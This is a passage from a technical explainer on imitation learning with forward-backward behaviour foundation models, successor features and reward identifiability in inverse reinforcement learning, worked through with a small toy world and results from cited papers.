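M^π(s, a, G) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ₊₁ is in G | s, a, π), with t starting at 0.

In a finite world, this is a row of the successor representation with the first action fixed. The definition uses sets of states because in a continuous world the probability of reaching any exact state is usually zero.

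The forward-backward (FB) framework, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, approximates the measure by a product of two learned vectors. For a finite world, it reads

M^π_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of s′ among the states in the training data. The forward vector F depends on where the agent is and which policy it follows. The backward vector B depends only on the state it reaches.

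As with the successor representation, the value under a reward r is the sum of visits times rewards. F does not depend on s′, so it factors out:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r = E_ρ[r(s)B(s)].

FB training makes the policy π_z choose the action that maximizes F(s, a, z)·z. If the factorization is exact, π_z with z = z_r is therefore optimal for r.

F also turns out to be a set of successor features. Let Cov B be the matrix E_ρ[B(s)B(s)ᵀ], and define the features φ(s) = (Cov B)⁻¹B(s). The discounted total of these features over the predicted visits is

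Σ φ(s′)B(s′)ᵀρ(s′)F = (Cov B)⁻¹(Cov B)F = F.

B supplies the features, F predicts their totals and z holds the weights, as in a universal successor features approximator, but FB learns the features and their totals with a single loss.

### What z keeps of a reward

The policy π_z maximizes the reward φ(s)·z. Substituting z_r gives B(s)ᵀ(Cov B)⁻¹E_ρ[rB], which is the least-squares fit of r by a weighted sum of the entries of B. The part of r that the fit misses has an average product of zero with every entry of B, so z_r depends only on the projection of r onto the features. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward orthogonal to all the features has a projection of zero, so the model gets no information from it.

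Suppose the training data contain the three routes of the small world equally often, so each exit makes up a sixth of the states entered. Let B give each state its original two features. The demonstrator's reward then has

z = [(1, 0) + (0, 1) + 1.6 × (0.8, 0.8)]/6 = (0.38, 0.38).

For the policy that goes to T3, F(S, a, z) is about (1.895, 1.895), and F·z gives the correct value of 1.44. But F and B predict the wrong visits for every state on the route.

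| State | True discounted visits | Predicted visits | Demonstrator's reward | Another reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | 0 | 0.316 | 1 | 1 |
| T2 | 0 | 0.316 | 1 | 1 |
| T3 | 0.9 | 0.505 | 1.6 | 0 |

The true and predicted visits have the same feature totals, so they give the same value for any reward in the span. The reward in the last column is outside the span, and the model predicts a value of 0.632 for going to T3 when the true value is 0. That reward's z is (0.167, 0.167), which points in the same direction as the demonstrator's, so the model produces the same policy for both goals and the agent goes to T3 in each case. The factorization could be exact if B had five entries, one for each state the agent can enter.

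### Pre-training without rewards

The successor measure has a Bellman equation of its own: the visits from s are one visit to the next state s′ plus γ times the visits from s′. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, write the resulting loss as

E[(F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γF_old(s′, a′, z)·B_old(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)·B(s′)].

Here s⁺ is an unrelated state from the data, a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′, and the learner draws z at random. The first term makes the predicted visits to s⁺ shrink by a factor of γ for each step of delay. The second term raises the prediction for s′, the state that came next. An actor network learns the policies at the same time by maximizing F(s, a, z)·z. This process uses no rewards or demonstrations.

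The pre-trained model's performance depends heavily on its training data. Pirotta and colleagues collected theirs with random network distillation (RND), an exploration method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, found that RND explored too little for a simulated humanoid. Even when trained on recordings of agents practising several tasks, the ordinary FB model scored close to zero on the humanoid. It did well only after Cetin and colleagues changed the policy training to favour actions in the data that the model rated better than its own average choice.

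### Six ways to infer z from a demonstration

With a known reward, the learner computes z by labeling a sample of states with their rewards and averaging r(s)B(s). For a goal state g, it uses a reward that is nonzero only at g and scaled by 1/ρ(g), which gives z = B(g). A demonstration specifies neither a reward nor a goal state, and Pirotta and colleagues turned several established imitation methods into rules for choosing z. In the formulas, E_E averages over the demonstrator's recorded states, and F(s, z) is F averaged over the actions of π_z.

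- Empirical reward pays the learner for states that are more common in the demonstration than in the training data, with r = ρ_E/ρ. The formula for z_r then reduces to z = E_E[B(s)], the average of B over the recording.
- Regularized empirical reward uses r = ρ_E/(ρ + ρ_E), which cannot exceed 1. It gives z = (Cov B)(Cov B + E_E[BBᵀ])⁻¹E_E[B].
- Behaviour cloning minimizes −Σ log π_z(aₜ|sₜ) over z. This is the only rule that needs the demonstrator's actions.
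- Feature matching minimizes E_E‖(Cov B)F(sₜ, z) − Σₖ γᵏB(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁)‖², with k starting at 0.
- Bellman matching minimizes E_E‖(Cov B)F(sₜ, z) − B(sₜ₊₁) − γ(Cov B)F_old(sₜ₊₁, z)‖², a TD loss on the demonstrator's transitions in which only z can change.
- Goal following aims for the state k steps ahead in the recording, with a new vector zₜ = B(sₜ₊ₖ) at every step.

The product (Cov B)F appears in two of the losses because it is the discounted total of B. In the small world, this total is (0.72, 0.72) for the policy that goes to T3, the same as the demonstrator's feature totals. For the recording S, X, T3, empirical reward gives z = (0.4, 0.4), which is halfway between B(X) and B(T3) and selects the same policy.

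The feature matching rule compares totals at every demonstrated state, whereas SFM compares them only at the start. Pirotta and colleagues explain why with a two-state world where one policy stays put and another switches state at every step. If runs start equally often in each state, both policies have the same average occupancy.

The choice also matters for a demonstrator in the small world who goes to T1 and T2 equally often. Its average totals from S are (0.45, 0.45). From S alone, the T3 policy is the closest match, with a squared error of 0.146 against 0.405 for a policy that goes to T1. But in X the demonstrator collected (1, 0), while the T3 policy collects (0.8, 0.8). When the error is averaged over S, X and Y in proportion to their frequency, it is 0.243 for the T3 policy and 0.203 for the T1 policy, so the rule picks a route that the demonstrator sometimes took. Empirical reward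 gives a z of (0.25, 0.25) and would therefore pick T3.

### Results from one demonstration

Pirotta and colleagues tested these rules on 21 tasks with a maze, a cheetah, a walker and a quadruped. The demonstrators were TD3 policies trained on the true reward. The score is the imitator's return as a percentage of the demonstrator's, and the table includes the published times.

| Method | Score | Time to get a policy |
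|---|---|---|
| Goal following | 77 | |
| Empirical reward | 69 | under 5 seconds |
| Regularized empirical reward | 69 | |
| Cloning by choice of z | 68 | 1 minute |
| Bellman matching | 59 | 4 minutes |
| Feature matching | 51 | |
| TD3-IL, trained for each task | 70 | 7 hours 3 minutes |
| Ordinary behaviour cloning | 31 | 3 hours 14 minutes |

TD3-IL uses the same exploration data to train a policy to visit demonstrated states. The pre-trained model scored nearly as well in a tiny fraction of the time, not counting pre-training. Choosing among the model's policies scored more than twice as high as behavior cloning, probably because each of those policies is already trained to maximize some reward.

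Feature matching targets the imitation gap most directly, but it scored lowest of the six methods. Its search starts from the z given by the empirical reward rule, so lowering the matching loss reduced the average score from 69% to 51%. Error in F is a plausible cause, because the search can settle on a z for which F wrongly predicts that the policy will match the demonstrator's feature totals. The empirical reward rule doesn't use F. The drop was largest in the maze, where feature matching scored 39% and empirical reward 70%.

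Goal following can also copy behaviour that no single reward explains. On demonstrations made of a series of yoga poses, each held for 100 steps, goal following scored 49.5, about the same as a specialized goal-reaching model at 50.8. However, it can follow only one recording, has no goal to pursue once that recording ends, and does not produce a policy that can be reused. Its lead over the other rules disappeared when the imitator started from different states than the demonstrator.

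### Sharper features and better choices of z

Projecting a reward onto a fixed set of features tends to lose spatial detail, which Cetin and colleagues call reward blurring. They address this by computing z in blocks. The first block is z₁ = E_ρ[r(s)B₁(s)], as before, and the second is z₂ = E_ρ[r(s)B₂(s, z₁)], where the features B₂ depend on z₁. If z₁ places the reward in the top-left corner of a room, B₂ can distinguish positions within that corner. In theory, two blocks are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to z.

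On a simulated robot arm that had to reach precise positions, these autoregressive features raised the return by about 15%. On nine standard locomotion datasets, the total score rose from 696 to 720, which was within the margin of error. Cetin and colleagues were surprised that much more expressive features had such a modest effect, and they suggest that limited exploration data or the simplicity of the tasks mattered more.

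Sikchi and colleagues found that the policy family often contains something better than the policy the formula selects. They split the action value into two parts,

Q_r = ψ·z_r + Q_(r − φ·z_r),

where the second part is the value of whatever reward the projection missed. One of their methods, ReLA, learns this part with a small network and then adjusts z to increase the total. The other, LoLA, tries several nearby vectors for a few steps each and uses the frozen model to estimate the rest of the return. It needs an environment that can return to earlier states.

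They tested both methods on 64 tasks with four pre-trained models. One was a humanoid model that *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) had shown to compete with methods trained for each task. Returns improved by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes. The policy's network weights stayed fixed, so the gain came entirely from a better z.

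Labelling a large sample of states with rewards can also take a lot of work. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, let the agent choose where to collect rewards. The agent keeps a least-squares estimate of the weights and a region of other weights that are still consistent with the observed rewards. At each step, it follows the policy with the highest predicted return under any weights in that region. An agent in the small world that has only entered T3 and received 1.6 cannot rule out weights of (2, 0), under which T1 would return 1.8. It therefore goes to another exit, where it learns more about the weights.

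In their tests, a few episodes were enough to identify the task. They also prove that the total shortfall over n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where d is the length of z, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes accurate successor features and a reward in their span. An imitator cannot use this method or those of Sikchi and colleagues unchanged, because all of them require observed rewards.

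### When the dynamics change

Like any successor features, F becomes wrong when the dynamics change, and choosing a new z cannot correct it. Mixing data from several environments doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the recordings come from a version of the small world in which actions a and b in S are swapped. Each action then leads to X in one version and Y in the other, worth 1.44 and 0.9 respectively under the demonstrator's weights. The model averages these to 1.17 for both actions, so its estimates give no basis for choosing between them.

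*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in a grid whose cells were rearranged between environments. The models adapted to new rewards when the arrangement stayed the same, but their performance collapsed when they trained on several arrangements. Adding a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience restored much of the performance. In a second test, a simulated humanoid tracked recorded human motion under varying wind and gravity. The table gives its average error in joint position.

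| Training | Familiar dynamics | Unfamiliar dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| One setting | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Many settings | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Many settings, with inferred dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Training on many settings helped under unfamiliar dynamics but made tracking worse under familiar ones. Inferring the dynamics reversed about 70% of that decline. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a transformer to summarize a sequence of transitions in a vector of 100 or 150 numbers.

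Both methods require training data from many different dynamics. Agrawal and colleagues wanted an imitator that copes with changes in dynamics after training in only one version of the environment. They kept the model and changed the cloning rule for z, which originally minimized the average difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's actions. Their rule minimizes the largest average difference that an adversary could produce by altering the dynamics within set limits.

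The simpler version, RBFM-Light, lets the adversary move a share ε of the demonstrator's occupancy to other states in the recordings. Suppose a policy has an error of 0.1 in 90% of the demonstrator's states and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.19. With ε = 0.2, the adversary moves a fifth of the occupancy to the worst states, which raises the average to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. Training therefore puts much more weight on fixing the worst errors, even in states that are rare in the recordings.

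This adversary may be unrealistically powerful. If the probabilities of each transition can change by up to ε′, the occupancy can change by at most γε′/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% change in the transitions gives a limit of 0.99, which excludes almost no occupancies. The second version, RBFM-Heavy, restricts the adversary to occupancies that the demonstrator's policy could produce under some dynamics.

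Agrawal and colleagues ran 60 combinations of task, training data and disturbance, such as heavier bodies, stiffer joints or weaker motors, with four demonstrations per task for the imitator. As the disturbances grew, the ordinary cloning rule lost the most return in most settings, and RBFM-Heavy usually lost the least. Choosing z took 1 minute with the ordinary rule, 5 with RBFM-Light and 10 with RBFM-Heavy, compared with more than five hours for robust methods that train a policy for each task. With 100,000 training transitions, no method was clearly better, and a consistent difference appeared only at a million.

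The pre-trained model's own policies generated the demonstrations, so some z was certain to reproduce the demonstrator. The demonstrations also came from the same dynamics as the training data, and only the conditions in which the imitator acted were different. A demonstrator with a heavier body or another robot's motors would be harder to imitate, because the imitator might be unable to match even the recorded feature totals.

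### Compared with successor feature matching

The two approaches need similar amounts of data for one demonstrator. SFM took a million steps in the simulator, and the largest training set in the data-size test by Agrawal and colleagues had a million transitions. But the foundation model can reuse its data for the next demonstrator, while SFM starts again. The model also needs no interaction with the environment once it has its data, which makes it the safer choice where that interaction is expensive.

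SFM, however, collects its own data, and as its policy improves it visits more of the states that matter for the task. A foundation model depends on what its exploration data covers. If that data doesn't include the states in a demonstration, the model's values for B and F there are guesses, and no choice of z will correct them.

SFM can also produce policies outside the pre-trained family. Suppose Y again has a fourth exit with features (0.5, 0.5), and a demonstrator always takes it. The exit's totals, (0.45, 0.45), are halfway between those of T1 and T2, so under any weights at least one of those two exits is as good as the fourth. No reward in the span makes the fourth exit the only best choice, so a model that trains one policy per reward need not learn to take it. SFM could learn it, because its policy has to match the demonstrator's totals and doesn't have to be optimal for any fixed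 reward.

Pirotta and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the pre-trained model can keep the imitator's return below the demonstrator's, even with unlimited demonstrations. As remedies, they suggest a larger model, better training data or fine-tuning the model after choosing z. Their scores and SFM's come from different sets of tasks, so the scores do not show which approach imitates better.

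## What a demonstration reveals about the weights

A behaviour foundation model returns one weight vector for a demonstration, but other vectors may explain the same demonstration equally well. Suppose the demonstrator's reward is exactly φ·w for some w. How much an observer can infer about w then depends on which alternatives the demonstrator passed up and how reliably it picks the best one.

### The cone of consistent weights

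Take a demonstrator that always acts optimally, and let ψ be the successor features of its policy. If it chooses action a in state s when it could have chosen b, then

(ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b))·w ≥ 0.

If this holds for every alternative in every state, no single change of action can improve the policy, so the policy is optimal under w. The small world gives two inequalities:

- In X, the demonstrator enters T3 instead of T1, so 0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂ ≥ w₁, which simplifies to w₂ ≥ 0.25w₁.
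- In S, it goes to X instead of Y, so 0.72w₁ + 0.72w₂ ≥ 0.9w₂, which simplifies to w₂ ≤ 4w₁.

Neither weight can be negative, and the ratio w₂/w₁ can be anything from 0.25 to 4. Any positive multiple of a weight vector consistent with the demonstration is also consistent, as is the sum of two such vectors, so the consistent weights form a cone with its tip at zero. The cone always includes zero, because every policy is optimal when every reward is zero.

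The ambiguity matters once the choices change. Weights (1, 1) and (1, 4) are both consistent with the original demonstration, but they lead to different choices if X gains a new exit with features (0.2, 1.2). Under (1, 1), T3 is worth 1.6 and the new exit 1.4, so the demonstrator would still choose T3. Under (1, 4), T3 is worth 4 and the new exit 5, so the demonstrator would switch. The preferred exit changes when the second weight is 1.5 times the first, a ratio well inside the range that the demonstration allows.

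The range would be much wider without the features. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterizes which rewards remain possible with unlimited demonstrations and no restriction on the form of the reward. In states that an optimal demonstrator never visits, the reward can take almost any value that does not make going there attractive. For example, if T3 is worth 1.6 and T2 has a separate reward, that reward could be 1.6, 0 or −100. With the two features, a reward of 1.6 at T3 means that the weights sum to 2, so T2 must be worth between 0.4 and 1.6.

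### Why matching leaves the weights open

Successor feature matching does not single out one of these weights. Its witness shrinks to zero as the learner comes to match the demonstration. Zero is in the cone, but it scores T3 and the new exit equally. Jain and colleagues define a fixed-length witness, but it is undefined at an exact match, where computing it would mean dividing zero by zero.

The direction of the witness just before a match is no more informative, because it depends on the learner's last mistakes. If the learner goes to T1 in 1% of runs and to T3 in the rest, the witness is (−0.0018, 0.0072). If it goes to T2 in 1% of runs instead, the witness is (0.0072, −0.0018). Each has a negative weight, so neither is in the cone. A researcher who saved the final witness as the demonstrator's reward could therefore end up with a reward under which the demonstration is suboptimal.

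The guarantee for imitation still holds, but the learner has no basis for choosing once the demonstrator might have behaved differently.

### What a noisy demonstrator adds

A demonstrator that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. In the BASIS example, the softmax demonstrator's choices determined the weights exactly. The demonstrator took T3 over T1 in 65% of visits to X, and the logarithm of the odds gives the difference in value, 0.8w₂ − 0.2w₁ = 0.6. An optimal demonstrator's choice of T3 would show only that this difference is not negative.

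This extra information comes from the mistakes, so it is scarce when the demonstrator is nearly perfect. With weights (10, 10), the demonstrator would take T1 only about once in 400 visits, and an observer with 50 recordings would probably see no mistakes. Likewise, in the sample bounds of *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the amount of data required for noisy demonstrators is inversely proportional to a lower bound on the probability of the rarest action.

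The inference also depends on the noise model. Suppose the demonstrator picks an exit at random in 70% of visits and picks the best exit in the rest. It also takes T3 65% of the time, but now every w₂ above 0.25w₁ predicts that frequency, so the observer can't tell how much better T3 is.

Models that all use a softmax can still disagree, because they value future choices differently. The demonstrator in the earlier calculation expects to keep making mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards, and a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator receives a bonus for randomness in every future choice. The table shows how often each would go from S to X under weights (1, 1). The last column gives the weights an observer would infer under each model from a demonstrator that goes from S to X in 59% of runs and from X to T3 in 65% of its visits to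 X.

| Assumed model | Goes to X under (1, 1) | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expects its own future mistakes | 59% | (1, 1) |
| Boltzmann-rational | 63% | (0.72, 0.93) |
| Maximum causal entropy | 72% | (0.13, 0.78) |

The last model leads to a very different result because X has two exits and Y has one. The bonus for randomness already makes X attractive, so an observer who assumes this model takes the modest 59% as evidence that the demonstrator likes T2. The inferred weights give T2 a value of 0.78 and T3 a value of 0.73, so a learner that optimized for those weights would go to T2.

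Skalse and colleagues prove that the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models leave the same ambiguity about the reward, but only if the observer uses the correct model and knows the noise level. They acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

### Reward shaping

Even with a known noise model, a softmax policy does not determine an unrestricted reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain this by counting unknowns. A world with n states and k actions in each has nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state. Cao and colleagues prove that for a maximum-causal-entropy policy π with noise level λ, one can choose any value v(s) for each state and find exactly one reward that fits:

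r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Two choices of v give rewards that differ by a shaping term, F(s) − γF(s′) averaged over the next state, as in ITD learning.

With fixed features, shaping creates ambiguity only if the span of the features contains a shaping term. In the small world, entering X or Y has features (0, 0), so its reward must stay at zero. This requires F(S) = 0.9F(X) = 0.9F(Y), so F must have the same value, c, at X and Y. The shaping term then adds c to the reward at every exit. To add c at T1 and T2, both weights must rise by c, but that adds 1.6c at T3 instead of c, so c must be zero. The features therefore rule out shaping, which is why the softmax demonstrator's choices could determine the weights exactly.

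If T3 had features (0.5, 0.5), raising both weights by c would add c at all three exits. Weights (1, 2) and (3, 4) would then predict identical behaviour, so no number of recordings from this world could distinguish them.

Shaping is harmless if the learner optimizes the reward in the same world, but a shaped reward can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose a learner without fixed features infers the shaped reward from earlier, with 0.9 for entering X, 0.6 for T3, 0 for T1 and 1 for T2. If it stores the 0.9 as a reward for action a, and the effects of actions a and b in S are then swapped, a still earns a reward of 0.9 although it now leads to Y. Action a has a value of 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 and action b only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the learner goes to T2. If it had stored the 0.9 as a reward for entering X, it would still go to T3.

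When rewards depend on the state entered and outcomes are random, there is a further ambiguity, because behaviour depends only on the average reward. If action a leads to X four times in five and to Y otherwise, raising the reward for entering X by 1 and lowering it for Y by 4 leaves the average reward for a unchanged. If the two outcomes later become equally likely, the same change lowers that average by 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can make a learned reward arbitrary wherever the dynamics change. The small world's features rule it out because X and Y both have features (0, 0), but learned features might not rule it out.

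### A change of basis

The weights w can also change without changing the reward. For any invertible matrix A, replacing the features φ with Aφ and the weights w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w leaves every dot product the same. In the earlier example with sum and difference features, the weights (1, 1) became (1, 0). The zero weight on the difference means that the demonstrator values the two original features equally, not that the demonstrator is indifferent to the second one.

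The description of the cone changes in the same way. The requirement that w₂/w₁ lie between 0.25 and 4 becomes a requirement that the second new weight have at most 0.6 times the magnitude of the first. Both describe the same set of rewards. With learned features, it is therefore safer to compare the predicted rewards of recognizable outcomes, such as T1 and T3, than to interpret a single weight.

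A penalty on the weights does not give the coordinates a natural meaning. The penalty in ITD learning is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it would be 2 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0), although the rewards are identical. The penalty favours a compact description, but the demonstrator's behaviour is equally consistent with both.

### When more environments or demonstrators help

An observer can narrow the cone by watching the same demonstrator make a new choice. If the demonstrator sees the exit with features (0.2, 1.2) and still chooses T3, w₂/w₁ is at most 1.5, and if it switches to the exit, w₂/w₁ is at least 1.5. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work that identifies a state-only reward, up to scale and an added constant, from demonstrations in suitably chosen environments.

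For maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators, Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough to identify even an unrestricted reward up to a constant, provided the demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics. For example, the true reward and the shaped reward above both make action a worth 0.54 more than b at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, a is worth 0.3 more under the true reward and 0.7 more under the shaped one. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would then choose a in 57% of runs with the true reward and 67% with the shaped one, so its reward could be identified from how often it chooses a.

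*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states Cao and colleagues' condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one can shape the reward differently in the two environments and get the same shaped reward in both.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues turn the condition into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They write the two experts' behaviour as a system of linear equations in the unknown state values and compute the rank of its matrix, which is the number of independent equations. In a world with n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

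Some rewards cannot be identified from any number of experts. If an agent's actions don't affect the weather, its behaviour cannot reveal whether it enjoys sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that an unrestricted reward is never identifiable when the state includes a variable that changes regardless of what the agent does.

Restricting the reward to known features can help even then. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a simulated firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so identifying the reward without features required a matrix of rank 799, but the matrix had a rank of only 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment. The extended test required a rank of 803, which the matrix had, so observing two experts was enough to determine the weights exactly, at (1, 1, −1).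 These weights are easy to interpret because the features have fixed definitions.

A learner may also generalize without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues observed experts under different wind patterns in a grid where wind pushes the agent around. Experts after the fourth added no new information. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but it led to the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

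The additional demonstrators can also be imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer knows an upper limit on how much return each demonstrator loses, and keeps only the rewards under which no demonstrator loses more than their limit. In the small world, we can fix the scale by requiring the weights to sum to 1. If a second person with the same goal always goes to T1 and loses at most 0.3, then w₁ must be at least 0.47, because the optimal return is 0.72 and T1 returns 0.9w₁. This lowers the largest possible ratio from 4 to 1.14, which establishes that T3 is better than the new exit.

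Kim and colleagues prove that adding another demonstrator shrinks the set of possible rewards if the new demonstrator tries actions missing from the earlier data and has a low enough limit, though a limit that is too low could exclude the true reward. All these results also require the demonstrators to share a reward. In ITD learning, drivers with different destinations help identify shared features, but one driver's choices do not determine another's weights.

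### Acting while several weights remain

A learner that cannot collect more data still has to choose a policy. The rewards consistent with the observed behaviour are called the feasible set, and Lazzati and Metelli compare several ways to act on it. The learner could optimize an arbitrary reward from the set, which works if that reward leads to the right choice. It could instead protect itself against the worst reward in the set or maximize its average performance over the set.

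The table compares these aims in the small world with the new exit. The weights again sum to 1, so w₂ can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and the average counts each value of w₂ equally. A policy's loss is the best available return under the same weights minus the policy's own return.

| Policy | Lowest return | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always T3 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Always the new exit | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
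| T3 in two runs out of three, otherwise the new exit | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Always going to T3 gives the highest guaranteed return and the lowest average loss. Mixing the two exits gives the smallest worst-case loss, because it limits the loss in either direction. Here, checking the extreme weights is enough to find the worst-case loss, but Lazzati and Metelli note that minimizing it is computationally hard in general. Minimizing the worst-case loss also requires a limit on the size of the rewards, since multiplying the weights by 10 multiplies every loss by 10.

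Minimizing the average loss is simpler. Lazzati and Metelli show that it is the same as optimizing the average reward, or centroid, of the set, because the best available return does not depend on the learner's policy and each policy's return is linear in the reward. In the small world, the average weights are (0.5, 0.5), which favour T3.

However, this average depends on the units of the features. Suppose the second feature is a distance, and the designer records it in millimetres instead of centimetres. Its values become ten times as large, so its weight must be a tenth as large to give the same reward. If the new weights must sum to 1 and the learner averages evenly over those consistent with the demonstration, it gets about (0.845, 0.155). In the original units these are (0.845, 1.55), and the learner goes to the new exit. Its behaviour changes even though the demonstration is the same,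 because weights spread evenly in the new units are not spread evenly in the original ones.

Lazzati and Metelli identify a related problem: treating every reward in a box as equally likely can make some behaviours more likely to be optimal than others. If both weights in the original small world are uniform between −1 and 1, T3 is the best exit for 19% of weight vectors, while T1 and T2 are each best for 41%. Lazzati and Metelli correct this by limiting the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of the reward itself, where an action's advantage is its value minus the value of the state. Every deterministic policy then corresponds to an equally large set of rewards.

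For an optimal demonstrator and an unrestricted reward, the centroid of the rewards consistent with the demonstrations is 1 for repeating the demonstrator's action in a visited state and 0 for any other action there. Optimizing it in the original environment gives an optimal policy, but in a new environment the learner tends to repeat the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in a ten-by-ten grid where they reversed the effects of the arrow actions. In the small world with actions a and b swapped, the learner would choose a, reach Y and end at T2. Averaging over weights on the state features would instead favour b, which now leads to T3.

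Another approach is to use a stated rule to choose one reward from those that fit the demonstrations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule and bounds the error in estimating the chosen reward from finite data. The rule makes the target unambiguous, but more data brings the estimate closer to the chosen reward, which may not be the demonstrator's own.

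*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) maximizes the lowest return over a set of possible rewards. The paper derives this set from an imperfect reward and its assumed correlation with the true reward under a reference policy, but the same optimization could use a set inferred from demonstrations. The correlation doesn't limit the reward for actions that the reference policy never takes, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. One version of the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With such a restriction in the small world, even the new exit, which nobody has tried, returns at least 0.36, as long as the weights sum to 1 and explain the original demonstration.

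## When learned features capture the demonstrator's objective

So far, the true reward has been φ·w for some w, and only the weights have been in doubt. If the features leave out part of the reward, the guarantee for imitation weakens too. Write the demonstrator's reward as

r(s) = φ(s)·w + e(s),

where e is the residual reward, the part that the features cannot express. Suppose that w has length at most B and that e(s) is never larger than δ in either direction. The imitation gap then has two parts:

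(μ_E − μ(π))·w + (E_E[Σ γᵗe(sₜ)] − E_π[Σ γᵗe(sₜ)]).

If the feature totals differ by at most ε, the first part is at most Bε, as before. In the second part, each sum lies between −δ/(1 − γ) and δ/(1 − γ). At worst, the demonstrator gains δ at every step and the learner loses δ at every step, so

imitation gap ≤ Bε + 2δ/(1 − γ).

Better matching reduces only the first term. With δ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is 10, while a reward of 1 per step would total 100. A residual of 5% of the reward can therefore lower the return by 10%, even if the feature totals match exactly.

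That worst case requires the demonstrator and the learner to visit entirely different states. If they distribute 90% of their discounted time over states in the same way, the residual cancels for that share and the second term falls to 1. However, matching feature totals does not guarantee this much overlap.

The corresponding bound for generalized policy improvement is much looser. Filos and colleagues include a term of 2δ/(1 − γ)² for errors in the rewards that their learned features produce. With the same numbers, this term is 1,000, ten times the total reward available, so the bound is uninformative at that level of error.

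### A harm that the features omit

Suppose that X has another exit, T4, with the same two features as T3, (0.8, 0.8), but going there does harm worth −1 to the demonstrator. T4 is worth 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. A learner that always ends at T4 has the same feature totals as the demonstrator, (0.72, 0.72). Its witness is zero, so successor feature matching (SFM) provides no signal to change its policy, even though its return is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 instead of 1.44.

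This is the worst case the bound allows. Weights of (0.6875, 0.6875) predict a reward of 1.1 at both T3 and T4, leaving residuals of 0.5 and −0.5 respectively. The residuals at T1 and T2 are smaller. Each run collects one reward after one step of delay, so the second term of the bound is 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which equals the actual gap.

More recordings would not help, because each one gives the same totals. The recordings do show the demonstrator entering T3 and never T4, but the features discard this information. Behaviour cloning could use it, and so could an adversarial method whose discriminator takes the states themselves as input, as long as T3 and T4 look different.

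Any third feature with different values at the two exits, T3 and T4, would also solve the problem by revealing the mismatch, even if it did not measure harm. For example, if the feature is 1 at T4 and 0 elsewhere, a learner at T4 has a witness of (0, 0, −0.9), which pushes it towards T3. Even random features can support good imitation, partly because any difference between the exits is enough to reveal the mismatch.

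### When teacher and learner see different features

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyses a learner whose features differ from its teacher's. One example is a human driver who thinks in high-level terms teaching a car that has only cameras and distance sensors. In the paper's model, the true reward is φ·w*, where w* has length 1, and the learner sees Aφ instead of φ. The matrix A can drop features or mix them.

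The learner cannot detect a difference v in feature totals if Av = 0. The *teaching risk* is the largest difference in return that an undetectable difference of length 1 can make:

ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The risk is 0 if nothing hidden from the learner affects the return, and 1 if everything that affects the return is hidden.

In the example with T4, the teacher has three features, and its weight vector (1, 1, −1) has length 1.73. The learner sees only the first two features. With the weight vector scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is 1/1.73 = 0.58.

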